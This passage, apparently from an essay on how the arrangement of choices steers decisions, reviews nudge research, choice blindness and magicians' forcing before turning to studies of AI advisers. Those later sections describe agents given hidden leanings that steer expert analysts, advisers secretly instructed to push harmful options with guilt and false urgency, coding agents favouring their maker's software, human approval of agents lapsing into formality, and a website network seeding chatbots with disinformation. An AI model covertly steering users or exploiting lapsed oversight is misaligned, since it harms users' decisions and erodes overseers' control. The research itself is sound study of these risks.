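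*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of unpublished studies by drawing on every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science inside government. Of these, it keeps 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, and compares them with nudge trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up (of a vaccine or a savings plan, say) by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, where it rose from about 17 people in 100 to between 18 and 19.

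The earlier working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020) helps explain the gap. The median nudge in a journal had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with about 10,000 for the median nudge-unit treatment. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its effect looks large, and researchers seem to have left most of the rest unpublished. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the remainder to differences between the nudges themselves. This combination of small studies and selective reporting, which the tobacco industry used deliberately, misled the field without anyone planning it. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, the median forecast was 4 points.

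The sceptic seems right about the typical government letter. If a designer can only send such a letter, most people will do what they would have done anyway.

### Why a small average doesn't limit a determined designer

The blog Data Colada argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless, even when they correct for bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives an example from the original pool. A cafeteria served larger portions on some days, and customers ate more. The effect size was 3.08, partly because everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation tiny. The effect size was about 0.80 when measured by calories in the whole meal. It is unclear what we learn by averaging this result with the effect of a reminder to pay a fine.

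The effects of nudges also vary a lot in the corrected models. Replication Index calculates that the true effects in the model Maier and colleagues used have a standard deviation of about 0.3. With an average of 0.04, roughly one nudge in sixteen would then have a true effect above 0.5, while some others would backfire. This share is rough because publication bias can distort estimates of variation as well as averages, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* points out in defence of the reanalysis. But Maier and colleagues themselves found evidence of variation in every area except finance, and accept that some nudges might work.

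The average effect matters less to a designer who can test several versions and keep the best. Suppose a consultancy has ten ways of presenting a decision. Nine have no effect, and one changes the choices of 14 people in 100. The average effect is 1.4 points, but the best version achieves 14. DellaVigna and Linos make a similar point when they call their estimate a likely lower bound. An organisation can adopt the most successful version from a trial, later designers can build on it, and the nudge units' constraints largely prevented them from changing defaults.

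The omission of defaults is serious. Szaszi and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about nudges, make an exception for them, and Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found an average effect of 0.68 across 58 studies of defaults, though the effect varied a lot. Maier and colleagues found evidence that nudges that provide information or assistance have no effect on average. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, their evidence was inconclusive.

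Finding the best arrangement takes feedback. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 short programmes, some of which paid small rewards, on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Of the programmes, 45% significantly raised weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but outside forecasters couldn't predict which would do best. MI5 had good feedback because it could read the Abwehr's messages. A consultancy also gets plenty of feedback if it writes a ministry's briefings for ten years, but almost none if it briefs the ministry only once.

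Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) tested a computer program that adapts to each person it steers. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two options on a screen to try to win a reward. The program, trained on other people's choices to predict how players respond to wins and losses, set which option would give a reward before each choice. Although it had to assign both options the same number of rewards over the session, players picked the option it was steering them towards about 70% of the time. One of its methods was to place the other option's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that option. If the program could steer players equally well towards either option, its steering effect would be 0.40. However, the stakes were tiny, and players made the same kind of choice a hundred times in one session, unlike people buying an insulin pump.

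A designer can also choose targets who already lean towards the desired choice. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports evidence that nudges work better when people already wanted the option that the nudge favours. Fortitude's targets were also already inclined the way its planners wanted. A designer therefore has less power over people with firm contrary views, but can still do much to influence the undecided.

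Nudge trials also test only a small part of what the pump regulator's consultancy could do. They rarely test the effect of removing an option from the list, choosing which studies a decision-maker reads, or redefining "safe". The evidence on nudges can therefore be a reason to doubt that the order of an agenda matters much, but we can learn little from it about the effect of a slanted briefing.

### Reasons people give for choices they didn't make

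Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't notice when an arrangement affects their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers at a bargain store judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

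Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe how they reached a decision, so they work out a plausible reason and report that. Their evidence included experiments in which outsiders, who knew only the situation, guessed much the same reasons as the people who had made the judgments gave.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) think the stocking study shows less than this. The shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right, and may have had a habit of preferring the latest one if it seemed no worse. Position would then have mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last, and a shopper who said "I didn't choose it because it was on the right" would have been telling the truth. That seems a fair objection to one question the interviewers asked. But a shopper who said they chose the pair for its superior quality was still wrong, because it was no better than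 the others.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further by switching people's choices after they had made them. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Three times out of fifteen, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Volunteers noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Of the volunteers who noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot such a swap in a future experiment.

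Strangers' faces matter little to most people, so Hall and colleagues (2013) tested political opinions. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, they asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered the answers so that the total put each person in the opposite camp, then asked people to explain the altered answers. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered total as their own. When asked again how they intended to vote, about 10% had switched coalitions. The researchers also reported that 48% were open to switching, but that figure includes people who had become undecided or had been undecided from the start.

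Some of these people may have assumed they had ticked the wrong box, or been too polite to argue with the experimenter. But politeness wouldn't explain very well why false feedback of this kind still affected people's stated attitudes a week later, particularly if they had explained the false answers in their own words (Strandberg et al., 2018).

Something like choice blindness would occur in an institution if a secretary altered the minutes and the board defended the altered position at its next meeting. Written records make this harder, since a member can check the minutes against her own notes. They may also make it more dangerous, because people tend to treat the minutes as settling what they decided.

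### Magicians who measure the feeling of freedom

Unlike choice blindness experiments, the methods magicians call *forcing* influence the original choice. Psychologists have begun to measure how free the audience feels when magicians use them.

Jay Olson and colleagues (2015) used a card force to influence which card people chose. Olson, who is also a magician, flipped quickly through a deck, letting one card show slightly longer than the others, and asked each person to pick a card they saw. Nearly all participants (98%) chose the target card, and only 9% noticed that he had influenced them. When a computer showed the cards in rapid succession, with one on screen longer, people chose the target only about 30% of the time, so the live performance made a large difference.

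Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn (2020) tested a subtler method. The performer made gestures that suggested a diamond shape and the number three while asking people to imagine a card in bright, vivid colours. Nobody saw any cards, so they could think of any of the 52. Of 90 participants, 18% named the three of diamonds, compared with about 2% expected by chance, and 39% named a three of any suit. Those who named the three of diamonds typically reported feeling free and in control, and most couldn't say why they had thought of it.

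Olson's audience hardly saw any card except the target, like a regulator with only one option on its list that it could seriously adopt. Pailhès and Kuhn left every option available and only made one come to mind more easily, as a nudge does. Olson's method was far more powerful (98% against 18%), yet very few of the participants in that study felt any influence.

We can use Olson's result in the earlier calculation of how strongly a feeling of freedom indicates that someone wasn't steered. Suppose a person is equally likely to have been steered or not, and we learn that they noticed no influence. If 91% of steered people and all unsteered people notice nothing, the chance that this person was unsteered rises from 50% to only 52%. Ordinary steering may be easier to notice than a card trick, because the performer has practised hiding the method, but the commissioners most need to detect designers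 who are also trying to hide something.

### How free people feel when the default is disclosed

Patrik Michaelsen and colleagues tested nudges in three experiments with about 2,000 participants. Some participants were assigned a prosocial choice by default unless they opted out, while others had to opt in or choose actively. The opt-out default led to more prosocial choices, but people given it didn't report less autonomy or satisfaction, even when they were told about it. When real money was at stake, they did see the default as somewhat more threatening to their freedom.

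In a laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions raised contributions, and telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. Critics had expected disclosure to spoil the effect. The philosopher Luc Bovens, for example, wrote in 2009 that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". Wachner and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments with several hundred British participants each and found no sign that a disclosed default made people feel less autonomous.

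Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications with nearly 16,000 participants. They measured the difference between disclosed and hidden nudges as Hedges' $g$, a version of Cohen's $d$ that adjusts for small samples.

| Outcome | Effect of disclosure ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the nudge was meant to produce | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
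| Favourable perceptions, such as trust in the source | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Unfavourable perceptions, such as a threat to freedom | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |

Disclosure seems to have made nudges slightly stronger, but this result depends on how the data are analyzed. Bruns and colleagues found no difference when they included only studies that also had a group without a nudge. One correction for publication bias reduced the effect to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. In several studies, the disclosure openly asked participants to help the researchers, which would make many people comply out of kindness. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two came from field settings. The safest conclusion is that, at least in low-stakes settings, disclosing a default doesn't usually weaken it much or make people feel less free.

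This result can support two of the views of freedom. Someone who thinks a choice made for sound reasons is free can say that people were told about the default, could easily reject it, and rightly felt free. Someone who thinks hidden steering removes freedom can say that people felt equally free whether or not they knew about the influence, so they evidently can't detect it by how free they feel. Both could be correct, since people may be right about how free they are in every condition and still, as with Professor Plum, be unable to tell from the feeling which condition they are in.

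Most of the disclosures also revealed a harmless aim, such as protecting the climate, which differs from a consultancy disclosing a financial interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed accurately, and others if the volunteer guessed high.

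| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess by the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Volunteers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers' guesses were higher than when they didn't know about the conflict. If a consultancy printed "we work for the manufacturer" on the cover of its briefing, the commissioners would have reason to be suspicious but no way of knowing how much to discount the advice.

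### Physicians, judges and officials

Training, experience and a reputation to protect may make professionals harder to steer or better at noticing it, but they can still misjudge how resistant they are. Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) asked 105 trainee physicians in San Francisco about gifts and other contact with drug companies. Sixty-one percent said such promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected. A few may have been more resistant than their colleagues, but the group as a whole can't have been.

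Unlike the survey, a study by James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) measured what physicians prescribed. Two drug companies had invited physicians at one hospital on all-expenses-paid trips to symposia at resorts. Most of those who went believed that the trip wouldn't affect their prescribing. Afterwards, the hospital's average use of one company's drug rose from 81 units to 272, and its use of the other's rose from 34 to 87. These increases didn't match the national trend. The physicians also heard presentations about the drugs, so some may have changed their minds for medical reasons, but they had still been wrong to predict that their prescribing wouldn't change.

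Hospitals have also used nudges on clinicians for better purposes. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviews attempts to get clinicians to talk to patients about what the patients want from their treatment. Across 37 studies, nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about 4.2. If clinicians had talked to 20 patients in 100 before, they would now talk to about 51. That is a far larger effect than the nudge units achieved with the public. However, the expected effect in a new setting ranges from cutting the odds by almost two-thirds to multiplying them by 47, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Many clinicians probably also thought they should have these conversations, in which case the nudge helped them do something they already wanted to do.

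Irrelevant material can sway even judges, who are in theory used to discounting it. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) gave 167 American federal magistrate judges hypothetical cases. In one, a truck with faulty brakes had badly injured a man, and the judges had to set his damages. Some of them first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case didn't reach the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, which was plainly wrong given his injuries. Judges who hadn't seen the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000. Those who had seen it awarded an average of $882,000, or 29% less, so a defence lawyer could benefit from filing a motion that was certain to fail.

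Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In one experiment, they showed them a table of numbers and asked which conclusion it supported. World Bank staff answered correctly about 65% of the time when they were told the numbers came from a test of a skin cream, but only about 45% when they were told the same numbers concerned the minimum wage. Their errors tended to agree with their political views.

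More evidence doesn't necessarily correct this bias. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information about public and private service providers. The politicians' existing attitudes influenced how they read it, and the influence grew when the researchers supplied more evidence. Neither this experiment nor the one at the World Bank included a designer who wanted a particular result, but a designer who knew an official's politics could use such biases by giving a long file to someone who already favored that result.

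### What changes when a committee decides

Nearly all these experiments tested people deciding alone. A committee's members presumably have the same blind spots, but its voting rule can enlarge or shrink an effect on individuals. Suppose a designer's arrangement raises each member's chance of voting yes by ten percentage points, and the members vote independently under majority rule.

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Three members: chance of approval | Nine members: chance of approval |
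|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 60% | Rises from 50% to 65% | Rises from 50% to 73% |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | Rises from 3% to 10% | Rises from 0.1% to 2% |

When a committee is evenly divided, the vote magnifies a small push because every member is pushed in the same direction. In a committee of nine, even the nudge units' 1.4-point effect on each member's chance of choosing an option would raise that option's chance of winning by about 3.4 points. If most members are firmly opposed, the push barely changes the result. The sceptic's argument from small averages therefore works well when members have a clear view, but much less well when the decision is close. McKelvey's critics likewise found that an agenda-setter has more room to influence the outcome when a committee is badly divided.

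Real members talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent. Discussion could help, since one member may spot what the others missed. Banuri and colleagues found in a further experiment that discussing the problem may reduce some of officials' biases. But members who have all read the same slanted briefing may still not discover the studies it left out.

Committees can also check for influence in ways that shoppers and card-trick audiences can't. They can have two halves of their membership consider the questions in opposite orders, compare this year's decisions with last year's, or have someone who didn't attend the hearing read the original files. These checks don't require members to have insight into their own minds. But they take time, and an institution that trusts its members' sense of independence may see no need for them.

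Members' reports are also hard to combine into an institution's account of itself. If the members of a hospital committee thought like Steinman's trainees, 61% would say that gifts from drug companies didn't influence them, but 84% would say that gifts influenced their colleagues. The committee could honestly report that most of its members were unaffected, or that most were affected, depending on which question it used in its annual review.

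## Experiments and cases with AI systems as advisers

Unlike a government letter, the pump regulator's consultancy could answer questions, spend hours with the commissioners and adapt its case to their doubts. AI systems can do that for thousands of officials at once. They also make better experiments possible, because researchers can give otherwise identical advisers opposite aims and see how much the decisions change, which they couldn't do with Garbo or a real consultancy.

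### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each received data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and had to recommend either offering the service to every farm or discontinuing it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, which writes and runs the code for an analysis and discusses it with the user.

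The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and had to drop that option if the evidence went against it. Nobody told the analysts about the coin flips. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the options, and OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the rate of agreement for each choice.

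| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally | By production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

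Choices like these can determine the recommendation. In a hypothetical cooperative of ten farms, nine small farms together grow half the crop and one big farm grows the other half. The service raises productivity by 2% on each small farm and by 8% on the big one. Counting every farm equally gives an average gain of 2.6%, which fails the board's test, while weighting farms by production gives a gain of 5%, which passes. Both calculations are valid, and the right one to use depends on whether the board cares about its typical member or the total harvest.

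The analysts matched the agent's lean 86% of the time, a steering effect of 72 percentage points. They would have matched it about half the time if the lean had made no difference.

Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 points. A Chinese news report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the influence.

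### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding the service or ending it. This had a much smaller effect. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the service. The main estimate of the effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 before adjustment for the analysts' characteristics. It describes both tests as one-tailed, which would make the evidence weaker than the same p-values from two-tailed tests.

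By this point the analysts had an estimate and the board's threshold to compare it with, so there was less left to argue about. It is unclear whether the agent could persuade them to recommend something that contradicted their own numbers. The estimated effect was 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110.

The 17 points also leave out most of what a designer could do, because they measure only what the fifth coin flip added after the first four had helped to produce the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. In the trial, separate coin flips often made an agent's leans favor different recommendations. A designer who wanted the service expanded would make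 all five favor expansion, and nobody has tested how much that would change the recommendation.

### Whose recommendation it was

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

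People can repeat an argument without deceiving themselves. Someone who has to explain why she weighted farms by production will naturally give a statistical reason, and she may not think to say where she heard it. OBOZ.UA reports a more telling result: the agent influenced analysts who thought of the recommendation as their own about as much as it influenced those who gave the agent the leading role. That comparison is rough, with only 50 people, but if it holds, how autonomous the analysts felt was unrelated to how much the agent steered them. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident as the rest.

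Unlike Petter Johansson's volunteers, who defended a photograph they hadn't picked, these analysts picked the method themselves and knew which one it was. But their accounts mostly left out why they had picked it over the alternative.

### How far the result generalises

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* lists the trial's use of a single task as a limitation. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings so they could measure the influence. In ordinary use, an agent may lean less firmly or present both options, and its effect may depend on how clear the task is and how settled the user's views are. The researchers designed both options to be defensible, so the result doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into an obvious error.

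Anthropic was studying its own product, but this is less worrying because the main finding is unflattering. The more flattering results come from a weaker comparison, with another 11 analysts who worked without an AI agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, against three of the 50 who had the agent. But these 11 had chosen to work without it and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. The main result doesn't depend on them, because it compares analysts whose agents leaned one way with analysts whose agents leaned the other.

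### Accepting a good argument

TecnoAndroid objects that people don't give up their intellectual autonomy by following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument. If sound reasons make a choice free, the objection is clearly right. The agents didn't lie, threaten or hide any option, and the analysts ended up with methods that a good statistician could defend. Experts learn much of what they know from other people's good arguments. The analysts are most like Regulator X, whose decisions a designer could change only in borderline cases.

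However, the agent's argument explains why an analyst used an acceptable method, and the coin flip explains why she used that one instead of the other. Had the coin landed the other way, most of these analysts would have defended the other method with equally good reasons. Defenders of the objection can answer that something equally arbitrary, such as a thesis supervisor's preference, would have decided the method anyway. If so, a single analyst hasn't lost much.

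The cooperative, unlike the analyst, still has a problem. It wanted an experienced person's judgment on questions that the data couldn't settle, and mostly got the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, and it makes little difference to the cooperative. Coin flips at least cancel out over many analyses. If a vendor's agents always leaned towards weighting by production, every cooperative that used them would tend to favour its big farms, even if each analyst had accepted a good argument. So the objection seems to answer the concern about the analyst's freedom, but not the institution's problem.

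### Advisers with a harmful aim

A second trial included advisers whose aims conflicted with the user's interests. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. One tried to help. Another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The third had a similar instruction and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems about either money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotions, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three worse ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking with the adviser.

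PNAS published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the published results. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 20 people in 100 would have preferred it anyway, between 56 and 67 would prefer it with a misaligned adviser. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for money and 20 for emotional problems.

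In the February 2025 preprint's figures, people were about equally easy to mislead about money and about emotions, whereas the published figures make money look nearly twice as risky. In the preprint, 42.3% of decisions about emotional problems moved to a harmful option with the plain misaligned adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one, a gap of about 30 points. For money, the preprint's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, so the gap is either 27 or 33 points. The two versions may not measure quite the same thing, but the effect is large in both.

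The tactics added little. In the preprint, the adviser with them moved 59.6% of financial decisions towards harm, slightly less than the misaligned adviser without them. The tactics may have made the influence easier to notice. Among people who discussed money, 28.9% of those with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of influence without being asked about hidden motives, compared with 13.2% for the misaligned adviser without tactics and none for the neutral one.

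In the published version, 86.8% of those who took financial advice from the plain misaligned adviser still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Sabour and colleagues didn't measure whether people felt free, which is different from finding an adviser helpful. But organisations ask their staff this sort of question about helpfulness before renewing a contract, and here the answers would barely have distinguished an adviser working for the user from one working against them.

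The neutral adviser influenced people too. In the preprint, it moved 31.7% of financial decisions to the best option, compared with 5.3% for the plain misaligned adviser. Much of the gap between the groups therefore reflects good advice that users of the misaligned advisers didn't get. A ministry that banned AI advisers to avoid being steered would also lose this good advice.

This trial is stronger evidence of manipulation than Anthropic's, but weaker evidence about experts. The advisers had a concealed aim that harmed the user, and the one with tactics sometimes made things up, so their conduct would count as manipulation on all three accounts. However, the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake and no colleagues or second source to consult.

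### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Institutions can often postpone a decision until they know more, but an adviser who always has an answer may make them less likely to do so. Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi released a related study in July 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, 3,132 people in five experiments answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. Some of them saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

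People who saw a suggestion were far less likely to admit ignorance, so they answered more questions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened these effects only slightly. Every suggestion was deliberately wrong, which explains the drop in accuracy but not why people became surer of false answers. In the pump case, a commissioner with such an adviser might never ask for the ten-hospital trial, because the adviser has already told her whether the pump is safe.

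In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used automated analysis to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for harmful influence. They looked for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leading the user to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Some users appeared to send messages exactly as Claude had written them.

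Users rated the riskier conversations higher than the rest. That fits Sabour's result, though nobody steered these users on purpose, and many had asked for what they got. The researchers could see only the text, so they couldn't tell what people would have believed or done without the AI. A rate of one in a thousand is low for any one user, but it still affects many people when a product has many millions of conversations. We can infer little from it about the rate in offices, where people ask different questions.

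### Leanings that nobody flipped a coin for

Real agents can have leanings without the secret assignments used in the Anthropic trial. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes 750 runs in which coding agents wrote software that needed an AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's own software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex, OpenAI's agent, used OpenAI's essentially every time. When told that the rival kit was faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude didn't respond in the same way. The companies may not have intended this, since a model could simply have seen more of its maker's documentation. A firm that accepts the code still ends up with the vendor's product as its default.

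The instructions an agent receives can matter as much as its training. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial AI agents identical sets of simulated data and asked them whether a signal could predict stock returns. The instructions differed only in one sentence, which either claimed that earlier research supported the signal, claimed that the signal was very unlikely to work, or was omitted.

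| Agent | Concluded that the signal works, after a sceptical sentence | No added sentence | After an optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The sentence had a steering effect of 29 points on Opus, 40 on Sol and 53 on Terra. It is reasonable to give earlier research some weight, and a human analyst would probably do so too. But the sentence named no study, and the optimistic version also produced more positive conclusions where there was nothing to find. A finance director who received the report could check every calculation without finding the cause, unless she also saw the instructions.

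An adviser with no aim of its own may even strengthen the effect of how someone else has arranged the options. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases Analysis Report* (2025) tested the decoy effect, in which adding an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more popular. People who chose without AI didn't show the effect, but those who saw an AI assistant meant to help them resist such biases showed more of it. The Behavioural Insights Team doesn't know exactly why.

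### The case for letting AI arrange a firm's choices

Michael Schrage and David Kiron, writing for MIT Sloan Management Review, want firms to have AI arrange their choices. They call a system that generates, refines and presents options to managers an *intelligent choice architecture*. They argue that organisations often decide badly because they choose from poor options, and that AI can find options managers would have missed and learn from the results.

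The pump regulator is a good example for them. If a system had proposed the hospital trial, the regulator's commissioners would have been better off on almost any view of freedom. And since some choice architecture is unavoidable, a firm might as well have a good one.

A system that learns which pumps kept patients out of hospital should offer better options over time. One that learns which proposals the commissioners approve will get better at obtaining approval, with feedback as good as MI5's. The commissioners could be happy with either system. Approvals arrive within days and patients' outcomes take years, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to train on approvals.

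Schrage doesn't want a system that merely gives people what they already prefer. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), he thinks an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can keep them from changing. He wants organisations to decide deliberately how agents influence judgment, and to use them to develop better decision-makers. The IDE describes his approach as theoretical, and the trials show that it could be difficult in practice, because the people whose judgment a firm wants to develop may not notice when the agent is making the judgment for them.

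### When approval becomes a formality

Most organisations that use AI agents rely on a person to approve the agent's proposals. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests when a task takes dozens of steps. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with that. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

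As the same users gain experience, they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, up from 5%. So they may be replacing a tedious check with a better one rather than giving up control.

Staff may no longer be able to read everything that AI agents produce. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, non-technical staff would need more than half a working week to read all their agents' output. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia observes that when a system works reliably for months, employees also learn that checking rarely changes the result. If an official spends ten minutes checking each recommendation and one in 200 is wrong, she works about 33 hours for each error she finds. Her employer will probably reassign her, and the agent will then have the real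 authority over those decisions.

Anthropic's remedy for coding is to show the user the whole plan in advance, so that people oversee the strategy rather than every step. It reports that users most want to exercise judgment over strategy. But the four choices in the farming trial made up the strategy, and on those the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. Turner, who works with data himself, recommends instructing the agent to set out such choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, which would at least show the alternative to the person who has to sign.

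### Ten agencies and one model

If several institutions consult the same model, they may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Anthropic, introducing a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, worries that AI's analytical choices "could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. IT之家 reports that the farming trial came with a related warning about false consensus.

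Suppose ten food agencies must each choose between two equally defensible ways of measuring exposure to an additive. If each is equally likely to choose either method, at least eight will choose the same one only about 11% of the time. If all ten consult a model that tends to recommend one method, and each chooses that method 86% of the time, at least eight will choose it about 85% of the time. Agreement among nine agencies would then be little better evidence than one opinion, much like the reports from Garbo's invented sub-agents, though an outsider would take it for a strong endorsement.

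Institutions had this problem long before AI. Agencies hire economists who learned from the same textbooks, and regulators copy each other's methods. A common method can also be useful because it makes results easier to compare. Using different vendors may not help, because models from different companies can lean the same way, as GPT and Claude did in Park's neutrally worded dilemmas. The size of the effect among real agencies is unknown. The 86% comes from agents with strengthened leanings, and nobody seems to have compared the decisions of agencies that share a model with those of agencies that don't.

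### Writing for chatbots to cite

Someone who can't control a model might still influence the text it uses. The best-known suspected case is a network of websites, often called the Pravda network, that republishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that they are meant for the software that gathers text for AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. When NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

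Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less disinformation when they tested four chatbots later that year for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. NewsGuard had chosen claims it knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a user seeking falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects where they could find little else.

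That explanation is more reassuring about major news than about obscure questions. When a ministry asks a chatbot about the war in Ukraine, the chatbot can draw on thousands of reliable reports. If an official asks about the failure rate of a valve in a particular insulin pump, there may be only three relevant pages, and a manufacturer could write two of them. The manufacturer wouldn't need to control every source, as Giskes did, because almost nobody else has written about the valve.

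Much about the Pravda network remains unproven. Its operators may have had another purpose, such as impressing their funders. A chatbot that cites a page may have found it through a live search, so a citation doesn't show that the network has altered any model's training. Above all, citation counts measure only whether the material reached the evidence environment, and nobody has published evidence that any ministry, court or company changed a decision because a chatbot cited it.

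### Tests of groups

All the trials described so far tested individuals. No published experiment appears to have secretly biased an AI adviser to a real board, court or agency and then measured that body's decisions. As with nudges, discussion might shrink the effect and majority voting might enlarge it. If three analysts each had an agent that favored the same option, followed its advice 86% of the time and voted independently, the majority would choose that option about 95% of the time.

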